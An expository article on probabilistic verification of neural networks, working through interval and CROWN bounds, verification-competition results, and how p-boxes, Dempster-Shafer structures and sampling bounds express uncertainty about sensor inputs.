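# Probability bounds for neural network outputs under uncertain inputs: what can and cannot be certified

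## The question and the terms it needs

Probabilistic verification of neural networks studies how to prove statements about the output of a network whose inputs vary at random. A typical case is a controller that reads two noisy sensors and computes a command, such as how far to open a valve. An engineer wants the command to stay below some limit, but because of the noise, the same physical state produces slightly different readings from one second to the next. She wants to know how often the noise will push the command over the limit, since she might tolerate this once a year but not once an hour.

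Formal methods, which establish facts about programs by mathematical proof rather than by testing alone, can give her a guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of crossing the limit is between 5% and 8%. Every such guarantee depends on her assumptions about the sensor noise. If those are wrong, the interval may be wrong too, even though the proof contains no mistake.

### The network, the property and the two distributions

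A neural network here is a function from a list of real numbers to a list of real numbers. A feed-forward network computes this function layer by layer, without loops. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result separately. In the notation of Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, layer k takes an input xᵏ, computes sᵏ⁺¹ = Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ, and outputs xᵏ⁺¹ = σ(sᵏ⁺¹), where the matrix Wᵏ holds the weights, the vector bᵏ holds the constants, and σ is the activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*,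 starts with the small example max(0, 2x + 1), which turns the input 1 into 3 and the input −1 into 0.

A property is a condition on the network's output that holds or fails for each input, such as "the command stays below 2". Nobody can write down a formula for recognising a cat correctly, as Albarghouthi observes, so people verify narrower conditions, for example that a robot keeps under a speed limit, or that a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Many methods require the property to be a linear inequality on the outputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) folds that inequality into the last layer, so the property holds when a single number is positive. For a limit of 2, that number is 2 minus the command. Some questions need several probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius,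 Leue and Sutter, 2025) treats one fairness criterion under which the ratio of a hiring network's acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants to its rate for advantaged applicants must be at least some threshold, commonly 0.8.

The network is deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same command, and only the inputs are random. An input distribution assigns a probability to each set of possible readings, and this induces an output distribution. The probability that the output falls in a given set is the total probability of the inputs that the network maps into that set. This is hard to compute exactly for a network of realistic size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, treat the exact value as intractable and bound it from above and below.

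A single ReLU unit is small enough to work out by hand. Let a be the error of the first sensor, anywhere from −2 to 2, and b the error of the second, anywhere from −1 to 1. The controller computes

z = max(0, a + b),

and the event of interest is that z is at least 2. Call this the example unit. Its range, the set of values that z can take, is [0, 3], because ReLU cuts off everything below zero and the largest possible sum is 2 + 1.

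Now suppose that each error is uniform, so that equal stretches of its interval are equally likely, and that the two errors are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The pair (a, b) is then a random point in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high, and the probability that it falls in a given region is that region's area divided by the rectangle's area of 8. The condition a + b ≥ 2 cuts off one corner, a right triangle with vertices (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Its two short sides have length 1, so its area is 1/2. The probability that z is at least 2 is therefore (1/2)/8 = 1/16, or 6.25%.

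More slicing of the same rectangle gives a coarse picture of the whole output distribution:

| Value of z | Probability |
|---|---|
| exactly 0 | 1/2 |
| above 0, up to 1 | 1/4 |
| above 1, below 2 | 3/16 |
| 2 or more | 1/16 |

The lump of probability at exactly 0 is typical of ReLU. The unit outputs 0 whenever a + b is negative, so half of the rectangle maps to that single value.

### Three claims that sound alike

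Someone who offers the engineer a guarantee about her limit may mean any of the following.

1. The property holds for every input in a set. For the example unit, "z is at most 3" is true of the whole rectangle. "z stays below 2" is false, and the single pair a = 2, b = 1 refutes it.
2. The probability of the event lies in a proved interval. With independent uniform errors, "the probability that z is at least 2 lies between 0.05 and 0.08" is a true claim of this kind.
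3. The probability of the event lies in an interval, with 95% confidence. Suppose that a simulation draws 1,000 pairs of errors and z reaches 2 in 58 of them. The standard exact method for proportions then gives an interval from about 0.044 to 0.074.

A claim about every input needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them. The usual tool for proving such a claim is a range bound, a set proved to contain every output the network can produce on the given inputs. But the result is all or nothing. An engineer whose controller misbehaves in one corner of the input rectangle learns that it can fail, but not how often it will.

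Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that properties of networks should be probabilistic. Training is a random process, so a trained network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and if it fails only on very unlikely inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. The argument depends on the failures being unlikely in use, and Mangal and colleagues concede that the input distribution is typically unknown and has to come from data.

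A more technical reason is that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no upper or lower limit. Li and colleagues point out that existing methods for range analysis can hardly handle such inputs. If both sensors had Gaussian errors, the range of the example unit would be every value from 0 upwards, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

A probability bound is an interval proved to contain the probability of the event. Li and colleagues obtain theirs by adding up the probabilities of input regions they have proved safe or unsafe, and they prove in their first theorem that the true value must lie between the two resulting figures. The interval's width reflects the regions still undecided. It is not a margin of error, because the true probability cannot fall outside the interval under the stated input distribution.

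A confidence bound is computed from random samples, and the 95% describes the sampling procedure. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, under which a 95% procedure produces intervals that, in repeated sampling, contain the true value with probability 95%, whatever that value is. Once computed, an interval either contains the true value or does not. The interval from 0.044 to 0.074 contains 1/16. But about one run in a hundred of the same simulation would give 45 or fewer pairs with z at least 2, and 45 pairs give an interval from about 0.033 to 0.060, which does not contain 1/16. Someone who saw only that second interval could not tell that it excluded the true value.

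*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the belief that a specific published 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found that misreadings of this sort were frequent and persistent. The risk is greater here because one sentence can contain two different probabilities. "With 95% confidence, the failure probability is below 8%" refers both to how often sensor noise causes a failure and to how often the sampling procedure produces a wrong interval. A probability bound involves only the chance of failure.

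Sampling is still useful because it works on any network one can run. Wang and Tsiotras note that higher confidence takes more samples, and Mangal and colleagues add that sampling may require a prohibitive number when failures are rare.

### Sound and complete

A method is sound if its stated bounds are always true under its assumptions. For claims about every input, Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Wang and Tsiotras apply both terms to probabilities by asking whether a property holds with probability at least η, a fixed threshold. A sound method answers yes only when it does, and a complete method answers yes whenever it does.

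Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints "between 0 and 1" for every network gives sound probability bounds, and a program that never answers yes is sound in the sense of Wang and Tsiotras. To be useful, an interval must also be narrow enough to show whether the probability is within the tolerance. For the example unit, the interval from 0.05 to 0.08 is narrow enough for a tolerance of 10%, but not for a tolerance of 6%.

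Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network, one operation at a time. Suppose the property requires some number to be positive for all inputs, and interval arithmetic returns the limits −1 and 4. The number may actually go negative, or the limits may be loose, and interval arithmetic alone cannot determine which. Boetius and colleagues explain that one can recover completeness by splitting the input set into smaller pieces and computing the limits again on each. They call an algorithm "probably sound" if its proofs are valid only with a certain preset probability. Confidence bounds belong in this category.

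A "sound" guarantee usually applies to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that exploit the order and precision of floating-point operations, and used them to fool every verifier they tested.

### Random inputs and unknown distributions

The figure of 1/16 depends on the assumptions that the errors are uniform and independent. A data sheet that gives only bounds of 2 and 1 on the errors supports neither assumption.

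Writers on risk distinguish the randomness of a quantity (aleatory or aleatoric uncertainty) from imperfect knowledge about it (epistemic uncertainty). A sensor's jitter, for example, is random. If nobody has measured how the jitter is distributed, an engineer can reduce that ignorance with a week of measurements, without changing the jitter. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) distinguishes four situations: randomness with a known distribution; randomness with a partly known distribution, such as a bell curve of unmeasured spread; ignorance that the analyst is willing to represent by a family of distributions; and ignorance for which the analyst is willing to give only bounds.

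A uniform distribution adds information, so it cannot stand for ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a cube whose side is known only to measure between 1 and 2 centimetres, so that its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres. The probability that the volume is less than 4.5 cubic centimetres is 65% if the side is uniformly distributed, but 50% if the volume is. The side and the volume cannot both be uniformly distributed, and someone who knows only their ranges has no basis for choosing between them. The uniform errors of the example unit are therefore an assumption about the sensors, and they need evidence as much as a bell curve would.

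When there are several inputs, how they vary together may also be unknown. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes how risk analysts usually model inputs. They first specify the marginals, where a marginal is the distribution of one input taken alone, and then the dependence, which is how the inputs vary together. For example, two sensors on one power supply may both read high when the voltage drifts. Many joint distributions share the same marginals, so the engineer has to record the sensors together to learn their dependence, even if she has already measured each one separately. Independence is one possible dependence among many, and Ferson and colleagues complain that analysts often assume it merely because they have no data on how the inputs vary together.

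Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that summarises part of the dependence between two inputs. In its usual form, it measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line. Independent inputs have correlation zero, but inputs with correlation zero can still be dependent. For example, let the second error in the example unit be b = |a| − 1. Then b is still uniform on [−1, 1], and its correlation with a is zero because the contributions from positive and negative values of a cancel, even though a determines b. The output reaches 2 whenever a is at least 1.5, which has probability 1/8, twice the probability under independence.

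A guarantee can allow for this kind of ignorance if it covers many distributions at once. Li and colleagues assume a single Gaussian distribution. They tested their method on benchmarks that include the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller. Their interval is proved only for the assumed distribution, so the guarantee does not cover the engineer's plant if its noise follows a different one. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that representing ignorance with a single precise model can create false confidence. They construct bounds meant to hold for every distribution compatible with the user's stated information about the marginals and the dependence. These bounds can be much wider because they must account for the worst compatible case, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues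 leave a working implementation to future work.

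## What a bound on the output range says about probability

If an engineer knows only the largest errors her sensors can make, she cannot compute the probability of a failure, but she can compute a bound on the network's output range. That bound may also determine the probability, depending on where it lies relative to the output limit and how much wider it is than the true range.

A single ReLU unit is too simple to show where the extra width comes from. Goubault and Putot use a network with two inputs and two layers as an illustration; call it the example network. Its inputs are again two sensor errors, a from −2 to 2 and b from −1 to 1. Both of its weight matrices are [1 −1; 1 1], so each layer forms one difference and one sum. The first layer computes

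s₁ = a − b and s₂ = a + b,

and applies ReLU to get h₁ = max(0, s₁) and h₂ = max(0, s₂). The second layer outputs

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂,

with no ReLU at the end. The hidden neuron h₂ is the example unit.

### Interval propagation

Albarghouthi describes one family of verification methods as executing a network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. In the simplest version, an interval takes the place of each number. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the rules that their verifier PyRAT uses. To add two intervals, one adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately. To negate an interval, one swaps its ends and changes their signs. An increasing function such as ReLU acts on each end. For the example network this gives:

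1. Since −b lies in [−1, 1], both s₁ and s₂ lie in [−3, 3].
2. ReLU replaces the negative ends with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 3].
3. Since −h₂ lies in [−3, 0], y₁ lies in [−3, 3], and y₂ lies in [0, 6].

The exact ranges are smaller, with y₁ in [−2, 2] and y₂ in [0, 4]. When a ≥ |b|, both hidden neurons are active, so y₁ = −2b and y₂ = 2a. Otherwise, at most one is active, and its value never exceeds 2, so the outputs stay within the same ranges.

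The intervals are too wide because they lose track of what the hidden neurons have in common. h₁ reaches 3 only at a = 2, b = −1, and h₂ reaches 3 only at a = 2, b = 1. The upper limit of 6 for y₂ would need b to be −1 and 1 at once. Lemesle and colleagues show the same effect in its smallest form: if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], though the answer is always 0. (This has nothing to do with dependence between the inputs. h₁ and h₂ constrain each other because both are functions of a and b, whatever the distribution of a and b.)

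Interval analysis takes only about two operations for each operation of the network. PyRAT can also round every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that its bounds hold in exact arithmetic, but this mode runs only on CPUs.

### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that keeps more of the shared structure. CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs and puts in numbers only at the end. The steps for an upper bound on y₁ are as follows.

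1. Find limits l and u for the number entering each ReLU. Here they are −3 and 3 for both neurons. A ReLU whose limits lie on either side of zero is called unstable. The others are already linear and need no approximation.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives h ≤ (s + 3)/2. The lower line can be any line h ≥ αs with a slope α between 0 and 1. Take α = 1/2 for now.
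3. Substitute backwards from the output. Since h₁ enters y₁ with a plus sign, it takes its upper line, while h₂ enters with a minus sign and takes its lower line. So y₁ ≤ (s₁ + 3)/2 − s₂/2.
4. Replace s₁ and s₂ with a − b and a + b. The a cancels, and y₁ ≤ 3/2 − b.
5. Maximise over the input box. The largest value is 5/2, at b = −1.

By symmetry, y₁ is at least −5/2. To bound y₂ from above, we use the upper line for both neurons, which gives y₂ ≤ a + 3 ≤ 5.

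The best slope α depends on which bound is being computed. For the lower bound on y₂, α = 1/2 gives y₂ ≥ a, hence y₂ ≥ −2, which is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic. With α = 0 the method gives 0, the exact minimum, but the upper bound on y₁ would rise from 2.5 to 3. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, forces the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues let the slopes differ from neuron to neuron and report certified robustness bounds up to 26% better than those of Fast-Lin. Later versions of CROWN choose the slopes by numerical optimisation.

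| Output | Intervals | Linear bounds, best slopes | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | [−3, 3] | [−2.5, 2.5] | [−2, 2] |
| y₂ | [0, 6] | [0, 5] | [0, 4] |

Tracking shared inputs does not guarantee a tighter bound. Zonotopes, another common representation, describe a set by a centre plus a sum of shared terms, each of which varies between −1 and 1. They pass through linear layers exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds one more term for the approximation error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) computes a range of [0, 3] for the output max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Intervals give the same range, although the output never exceeds 2. Some of the excess arises because the band used to approximate the unstable ReLU is twice as high as necessary. The narrowest band with parallel sides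 would lower the upper bound to 2.5.

### How far range verifiers reach

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound the outputs of a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The best current tools combine such bounds with repeated splitting, a method called branch and bound. The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares these tools. In each task, a tool receives a network, a set of inputs and a property, and must either prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find a counterexample before time runs out.

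α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, has won every edition since 2021, including the one that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the latest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 tasks and no recorded wrong answer. Its two developers had it written in two months by an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

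Three tools can now solve all 186 tasks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons each, within about two minutes per task. They find 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. When researchers first posed these tasks, some took days and some never finished. Splitting accounts for much of this improvement. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that tries plain CROWN bounds and then CROWN with optimised slopes but never splits, found only 54 of the 139 proofs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 harder tasks, drawn from image classifiers with state-of-the-art certified robustness. It also proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties let only a few pixels vary.

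The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The scores therefore don't show whether ACT's extra proofs are correct.

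### From a range to a probability

Let X be a set that contains the inputs with probability 1, R a range bound for X, and S the set of outputs that satisfy the property.

If R lies inside S, every input in X satisfies the property. Since the input falls in X with probability 1, the property holds with probability 1, however the inputs are distributed within X or vary together. For example, the linear bounds above prove that y₂ is at most 5 with probability 1 for every distribution on the input box. If R lies entirely outside S, the property holds with probability 0.

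When R lies partly inside S and partly outside, R may simply be too loose. Suppose the property is "y₂ is at most 4.5". The bound [0, 5] is too loose to prove it, but the exact range [0, 4] lies inside the safe set, so the property holds with probability 1. A tight enough bound would prove this.

If the exact output range contains both safe and unsafe outputs, computing the range more precisely cannot improve the probability bound. For example, suppose the property is "y₂ is at most 3". The input (0, 0) gives y₂ = 0, which is safe, and the input (2, 0) gives y₂ = 4, which is unsafe. The property has probability 1 under a distribution that always produces (0, 0), probability 0 under one that always produces (2, 0), and any probability in between under a suitable mixture of the two. The same input box and range bound apply to all of these distributions, so the only probability bound that follows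 is [0, 1].

Assuming that the inputs are independent does not narrow the range of possible failure probabilities. If we turn a safe input in the box into an unsafe one by changing one coordinate at a time, at some step a single change turns a safe output into an unsafe one. Suppose only that coordinate is random, taking its unsafe value with probability q and its safe value otherwise, while the other inputs are constant. Constants are independent of everything, so the inputs are independent, and the failure probability is q. Since q can be any number from 0 to 1, the engineer has to know something about the individual distributions to narrow the range. For instance, y₂ exceeds 3 exactly when a exceeds 1.5, which has probability 1/8 if both errors are uniform.

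### Verifying a region of known mass

A range verifier can use knowledge of the input distribution without any change to its code. Suppose it proves the property for every input in a region A, and the input falls in A with probability at least 1 − δ. Then the property holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because it can fail only outside A.

For the example unit, let A be the set of all pairs (a, b) with a below 1. Since b is at most 1, the sum a + b stays below 2 throughout A. With a uniform on [−2, 2], A has probability 3/4, so z reaches 2 with probability at most 0.25. If a and b are independent, the true probability is 0.0625, so the bound is four times too high. However, the bound requires only the distribution of a and the limits on b.

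This approach also handles Gaussian noise, for which the full output range is often infinite. One can cut each input off at three standard deviations from its mean, verify the resulting box, and count everything outside it as a failure. A Gaussian input stays within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. For five independent inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the box has probability 0.9973⁵, or about 0.987. If the property is proved on the box, it holds with at least that probability.

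With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, the same calculation gives 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.12. Each pixel rarely leaves its interval, but in most images at least one does. Proving that the property holds throughout this box therefore guarantees only that it holds with probability at least 0.12. Raising the guarantee back to 0.987 requires a box that extends about 4.3 standard deviations in every direction, and the property may not hold everywhere in that larger box.

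Using a ball instead of a box can tighten the output bound. For 784 independent Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1, a ball of radius 29.6 around the mean also has probability 0.987, and CROWN can compute bounds over both shapes. If the network adds up all the inputs, the sum can be about 3,370 from its mean on the box but only about 830 on the ball. If the output depends on a single input, the ball is worse because that input can be 29.6 from its mean, compared with 4.3 on the box.

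All these figures for several inputs assume that the inputs are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the probability of the region can only be bounded. One can also verify many small regions and add up their probabilities, as branch and bound does to compute probability bounds.

### Using means and variances

Sometimes the engineer knows the average and the spread of a quantity but not its distribution. Cantelli's inequality turns these two numbers into a probability bound. For a quantity with variance σ², the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

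σ² / (σ² + t²), for any t above 0.

To prove the formula, let X be the quantity minus its mean. If X ≥ t, then (X + c)² ≥ (t + c)² for any c ≥ 0. The average of (X + c)² is σ² + c². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The probability that X ≥ t is therefore at most (σ² + c²)/(t + c)². Choosing c = σ²/t minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

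In the example unit, z is at least 2 exactly when a + b is at least 2. A uniform quantity on an interval of width w has variance w²/12, so a has variance 4/3 and b has variance 1/3. If the two errors are uncorrelated, a + b has mean 0 and variance 5/3. Cantelli's inequality with t = 2 then bounds the probability that z is at least 2 by (5/3)/(5/3 + 4) = 5/17, or about 0.294.

This bound is nearly five times the true 0.0625 and weaker than the 0.25 from verifying one region. No better bound follows from the mean and variance alone. If a + b equaled 2 with probability 5/17 and −5/6 with probability 12/17, its mean would be 0, its variance would be 5/3, and its probability of reaching 2 would equal the bound. Both values lie between −3 and 3, so improving the bound requires more information about the distribution than its mean, variance and range.

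The calculation assumes only that a and b are uncorrelated, so it also covers the case b = |a| − 1, where z reaches 2 with probability 1/8. If the correlation is unknown, the variance of a + b can be as high as 3, which happens when the two errors rise and fall together. The bound then increases to 3/7, about 0.43.

The variance of a deep network's output is hard to compute because the network is nonlinear, but CROWN's linear bounds can be used to bound probabilities without it. On the input box, y₂ is at most a + 3, so y₂ can reach 3.5 only if a is at least 0.5. If a is uniform, the probability that y₂ reaches 3.5 is therefore at most 0.375, and its true value is 0.0625. The output range [0, 5] alone allows any probability from 0 to 1. If only the mean and variance of a are known, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.84. If inputs can fall outside the box, the probability of that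 must be added to the bound, because the linear bounds hold only inside the box.

### Random noise and adversaries

If a range bound lies inside the safe set, the failure probability is zero, but a small failure probability does not imply that no input fails. The example unit stays below 2 with probability 0.9375 under independent uniform errors, but it outputs 3 when a = 2 and b = 1. If someone who controls the inputs chooses that pair every time, the input distribution is a point mass on a failing input, and a guarantee proved for uniform errors does not apply.

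The gap widens with the number of inputs. Suppose a network adds up 784 inputs, each uniform on [−1, 1], and fails when the sum reaches 392, half its maximum. If the inputs are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about 16, so failure lies 24 standard deviations from the mean. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of failure by 0.0017. Hoeffding's inequality, which also uses the independence and the limits on each input, gives a bound of e⁻⁹⁸, less than 10⁻⁴². An adversary can still cause failure by setting every input to 0.5. Failure can be common even without an adversary. If one disturbance keeps all the inputs equal, the sum reaches 392 with probability 1/4.

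Results from VNN-COMP 2026 suggest that a search guided by the network's gradients can find many more violations than a black-box search. The safeNLP benchmark consists of small text classifiers with 30 inputs and allows 20 seconds per property. SuperSimple, which follows the gradients to look for counterexamples, found violations of 662 properties. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, found 203 on the same type of machine. It tries points spread evenly over the input set and then searches around the most extreme outputs. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, SobolBox found slightly more violations, 42 against 38. The comparison is rough because SobolBox does more than sample and the two tools differ in start-up time. But it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which failures that are easy to find with a directed search become hard to hit by chance as the number of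 inputs grows.

A range bound protects against an adversary, but only within the set of inputs it covers. Most verifiers check local robustness, meaning that the network assigns the same class to every input in a small neighbourhood of a given input. Athavale and colleagues point out that such checks may miss unsafe behaviour outside that neighbourhood. They instead verify a global property, which requires any two nearby inputs to receive the same class if the network is confident about both. This is much harder because the proof has to cover all pairs of inputs. Earlier verifiers for such properties handled networks with about 15 ReLU neurons, while theirs handles up to 500.

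## Stating what is known about the inputs

The engineer may know the joint distribution of the errors a and b, or only the limits printed on a data sheet. A stronger claim about the errors gives a narrower probability bound but needs more evidence.

### Descriptions that fix one distribution

A full joint distribution over the inputs determines the probability of every output event. To justify one directly from data, an engineer must record all the inputs simultaneously during operation, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. For example, dividing each of five inputs into ten bins gives 100,000 combinations to fill with data.

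An analyst can also fit a model of the inputs to data. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) train an invertible neural network, called a flow model, to turn a simple random quantity into one that resembles the data. Its design lets them compute the region of most typical inputs that holds a chosen share of the model's probability, say 99%, and give that region to an ordinary verifier. In one experiment, they searched for images that a digit classifier labels 0 or 9 with low confidence. Restricting the search to such a region produced counterexamples from within the learned distribution, whereas the unrestricted search returned meaningless noise. The 99% refers to the flow model's probability, so if the model fits badly, real inputs may fall outside the region much more often than 1% of the time.

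If the inputs are independent, their marginal distributions determine the joint distribution, because the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. An engineer can then measure each sensor on its own, but she still has to give evidence that the sensors are independent. She might show that they share no power supply or housing, and check joint recordings for signs of dependence.

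Benchmarks often choose input distributions without establishing what is known about the inputs. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda model the five ACAS Xu inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) as independent Gaussians centred in the input box, with a standard deviation of one third of the distance to its edge. These parameters come from the box rather than flight data, so the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing algorithms but don't measure how often an aircraft would receive bad advice. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises readers to check whether an input distribution arises from the problem or was constructed, for instance by sampling uniformly.

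When inputs share a cause, a Bayesian network can describe the link. It is a diagram with arrows between quantities, plus the distribution of each quantity given those that point to it. If the supply voltage v disturbs both sensors, arrows run from v to a and from v to b, and the joint distribution is

p(v) · p(a | v) · p(b | v).

The missing arrow between a and b represents the claim that they are independent once v is fixed. A wiring diagram can support that claim, and tests at several fixed voltages can provide the conditional distributions. Leaving out arrows can greatly reduce how many probabilities must be specified. A full table for ten yes-or-no quantities has 1,023 free entries, but 40 numbers are enough if at most two arrows point to each quantity.

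Specifying a joint Gaussian takes only the means and the covariance matrix, which together are 20 numbers for five inputs. The usual argument for assuming a Gaussian is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small, roughly independent errors is close to Gaussian. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, complain that risk analysts abuse this theorem, which also requires the parts of the sum to be independent and of similar variance. The Gaussian assumption matters because, as Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, covariance alone does not determine a joint distribution. If a and b are jointly Gaussian with the variances of the uniform errors, a + b reaches 2 with probability 0.061 at correlation 0 and 0.095 at correlation 0.5.

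Separate tests of each sensor give evidence only about the marginal distributions, not about how the inputs depend on each other. Any copula is then possible, so the probability of an event that involves both inputs is generally known only to within an interval.

### P-boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures

A single marginal may be uncertain too. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor error X is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but its mean may be anywhere in [0, 1]. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Write Φ for this function when the mean is 0. A larger mean shifts probability to the right, so

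Φ(x − 1) ≤ F(x) ≤ Φ(x) for every x.

These two curves form a p-box. In general, a p-box is a pair of non-decreasing functions L and U, with values in [0, 1] and L(x) ≤ U(x) for every x. It represents all distributions whose cumulative distribution function F satisfies L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x. Here the probability that X is at least 2 lies between 1 − Φ(2) and 1 − Φ(1), which are about 0.023 and 0.159.

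The p-box drops the information that X is Gaussian. If we round a Gaussian with mean 0 up to the next whole number, the result still lies in the p-box, because rounding up adds between 0 and 1. Dropping this information doesn't widen the probability bounds for events such as "X is at least 2", because Gaussians attain both limits. It can widen them a lot for events that bound X on both sides. A Gaussian with mean in [0, 1] falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341 to 0.383, while the p-box permits anything from 0 to 0.683.

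A Dempster-Shafer structure is a finite list of sets E₁, …, Eₙ, called focal elements, with positive masses m₁, …, mₙ that add up to 1. Each mass lies somewhere in its set, but nobody claims to know where. For any set S of values, define

- Bel(S), the belief in S, as the total mass of the focal elements that lie inside S;
- Pl(S), the plausibility of S, as the total mass of the focal elements that overlap S.

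The probability of S is then at least Bel(S) and at most Pl(S).

To convert a p-box into such a structure, cut the probability scale from 0 to 1 into slices. For each slice, the interval starts where U reaches the slice's lower level and ends where L reaches its upper level. Take the slice from 0.5 to 0.75. Φ(x) reaches 0.5 at x = 0, and Φ(x − 1) reaches 0.75 at x = 1.67, so the interval is [0, 1.67]. Four slices give:

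| Slice | Focal element | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | everything up to 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | [−0.67, 1] | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | [0, 1.67] | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | everything from 0.67 | 0.25 |

Only the last interval contains values of 2 or more, and it also contains smaller values, so the probability that X is at least 2 is between 0 and 0.25. With 100 slices, the standard choice of Ferson and colleagues, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.16, nearly as tight as those from the p-box itself.

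To convert the intervals back to a p-box, take U(x) as the total mass of the intervals that start at or below x, and L(x) as the total mass of those that end at or below x. At x = 1, the four intervals give L = 0.5 and U = 1, while the original p-box had L = 0.5 and U = 0.841. The new p-box is wider and encloses the original.

Converting a structure to a p-box can also lose information. Ferson and colleagues give an example of two structures that lead to the same p-box. The first puts mass 0.5 on each of [1, 3] and [2, 4], and the second puts mass 0.5 on each of [1, 4] and [2, 3]. The probability of the interval [2, 3] is at least 0.5 under the second structure but can be zero under the first.

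Infinite intervals are awkward to compute with, so Ferson and colleagues cut them off, arguing that no physical quantity is infinite. For a Gaussian, one then has to add the probability of the removed tails to the bound, as with the box of three standard deviations.

The focal elements suit network verification because interval arithmetic can carry them through the layers. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues also let each mass be an interval, which helps when the masses are estimates. It must be possible to pick one mass from each interval so that they add up to 1, so the lower limits must total at most 1 and the upper limits at least 1.

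### Bands from data

Measurements can yield a p-box without any assumption about its shape. An engineer records a reading of 15 ± 4 as the interval [11, 19] and gives each of her n intervals a mass of 1/n. A reading of "below the detection limit" becomes an interval from zero to that limit if the quantity cannot be negative. The resulting p-box accounts for the imprecision of the readings, but not for the uncertainty from having only n of them.

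The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality deals with the missing readings. Take n independent readings from the same distribution F, and let F̂(x) be the share of them that are at most x. The probability that F̂ and F differ by more than ε at any x is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). The curves F̂ − ε and F̂ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1, form a p-box that contains F with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.136 for 100 readings, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. Halving ε takes four times as many readings.

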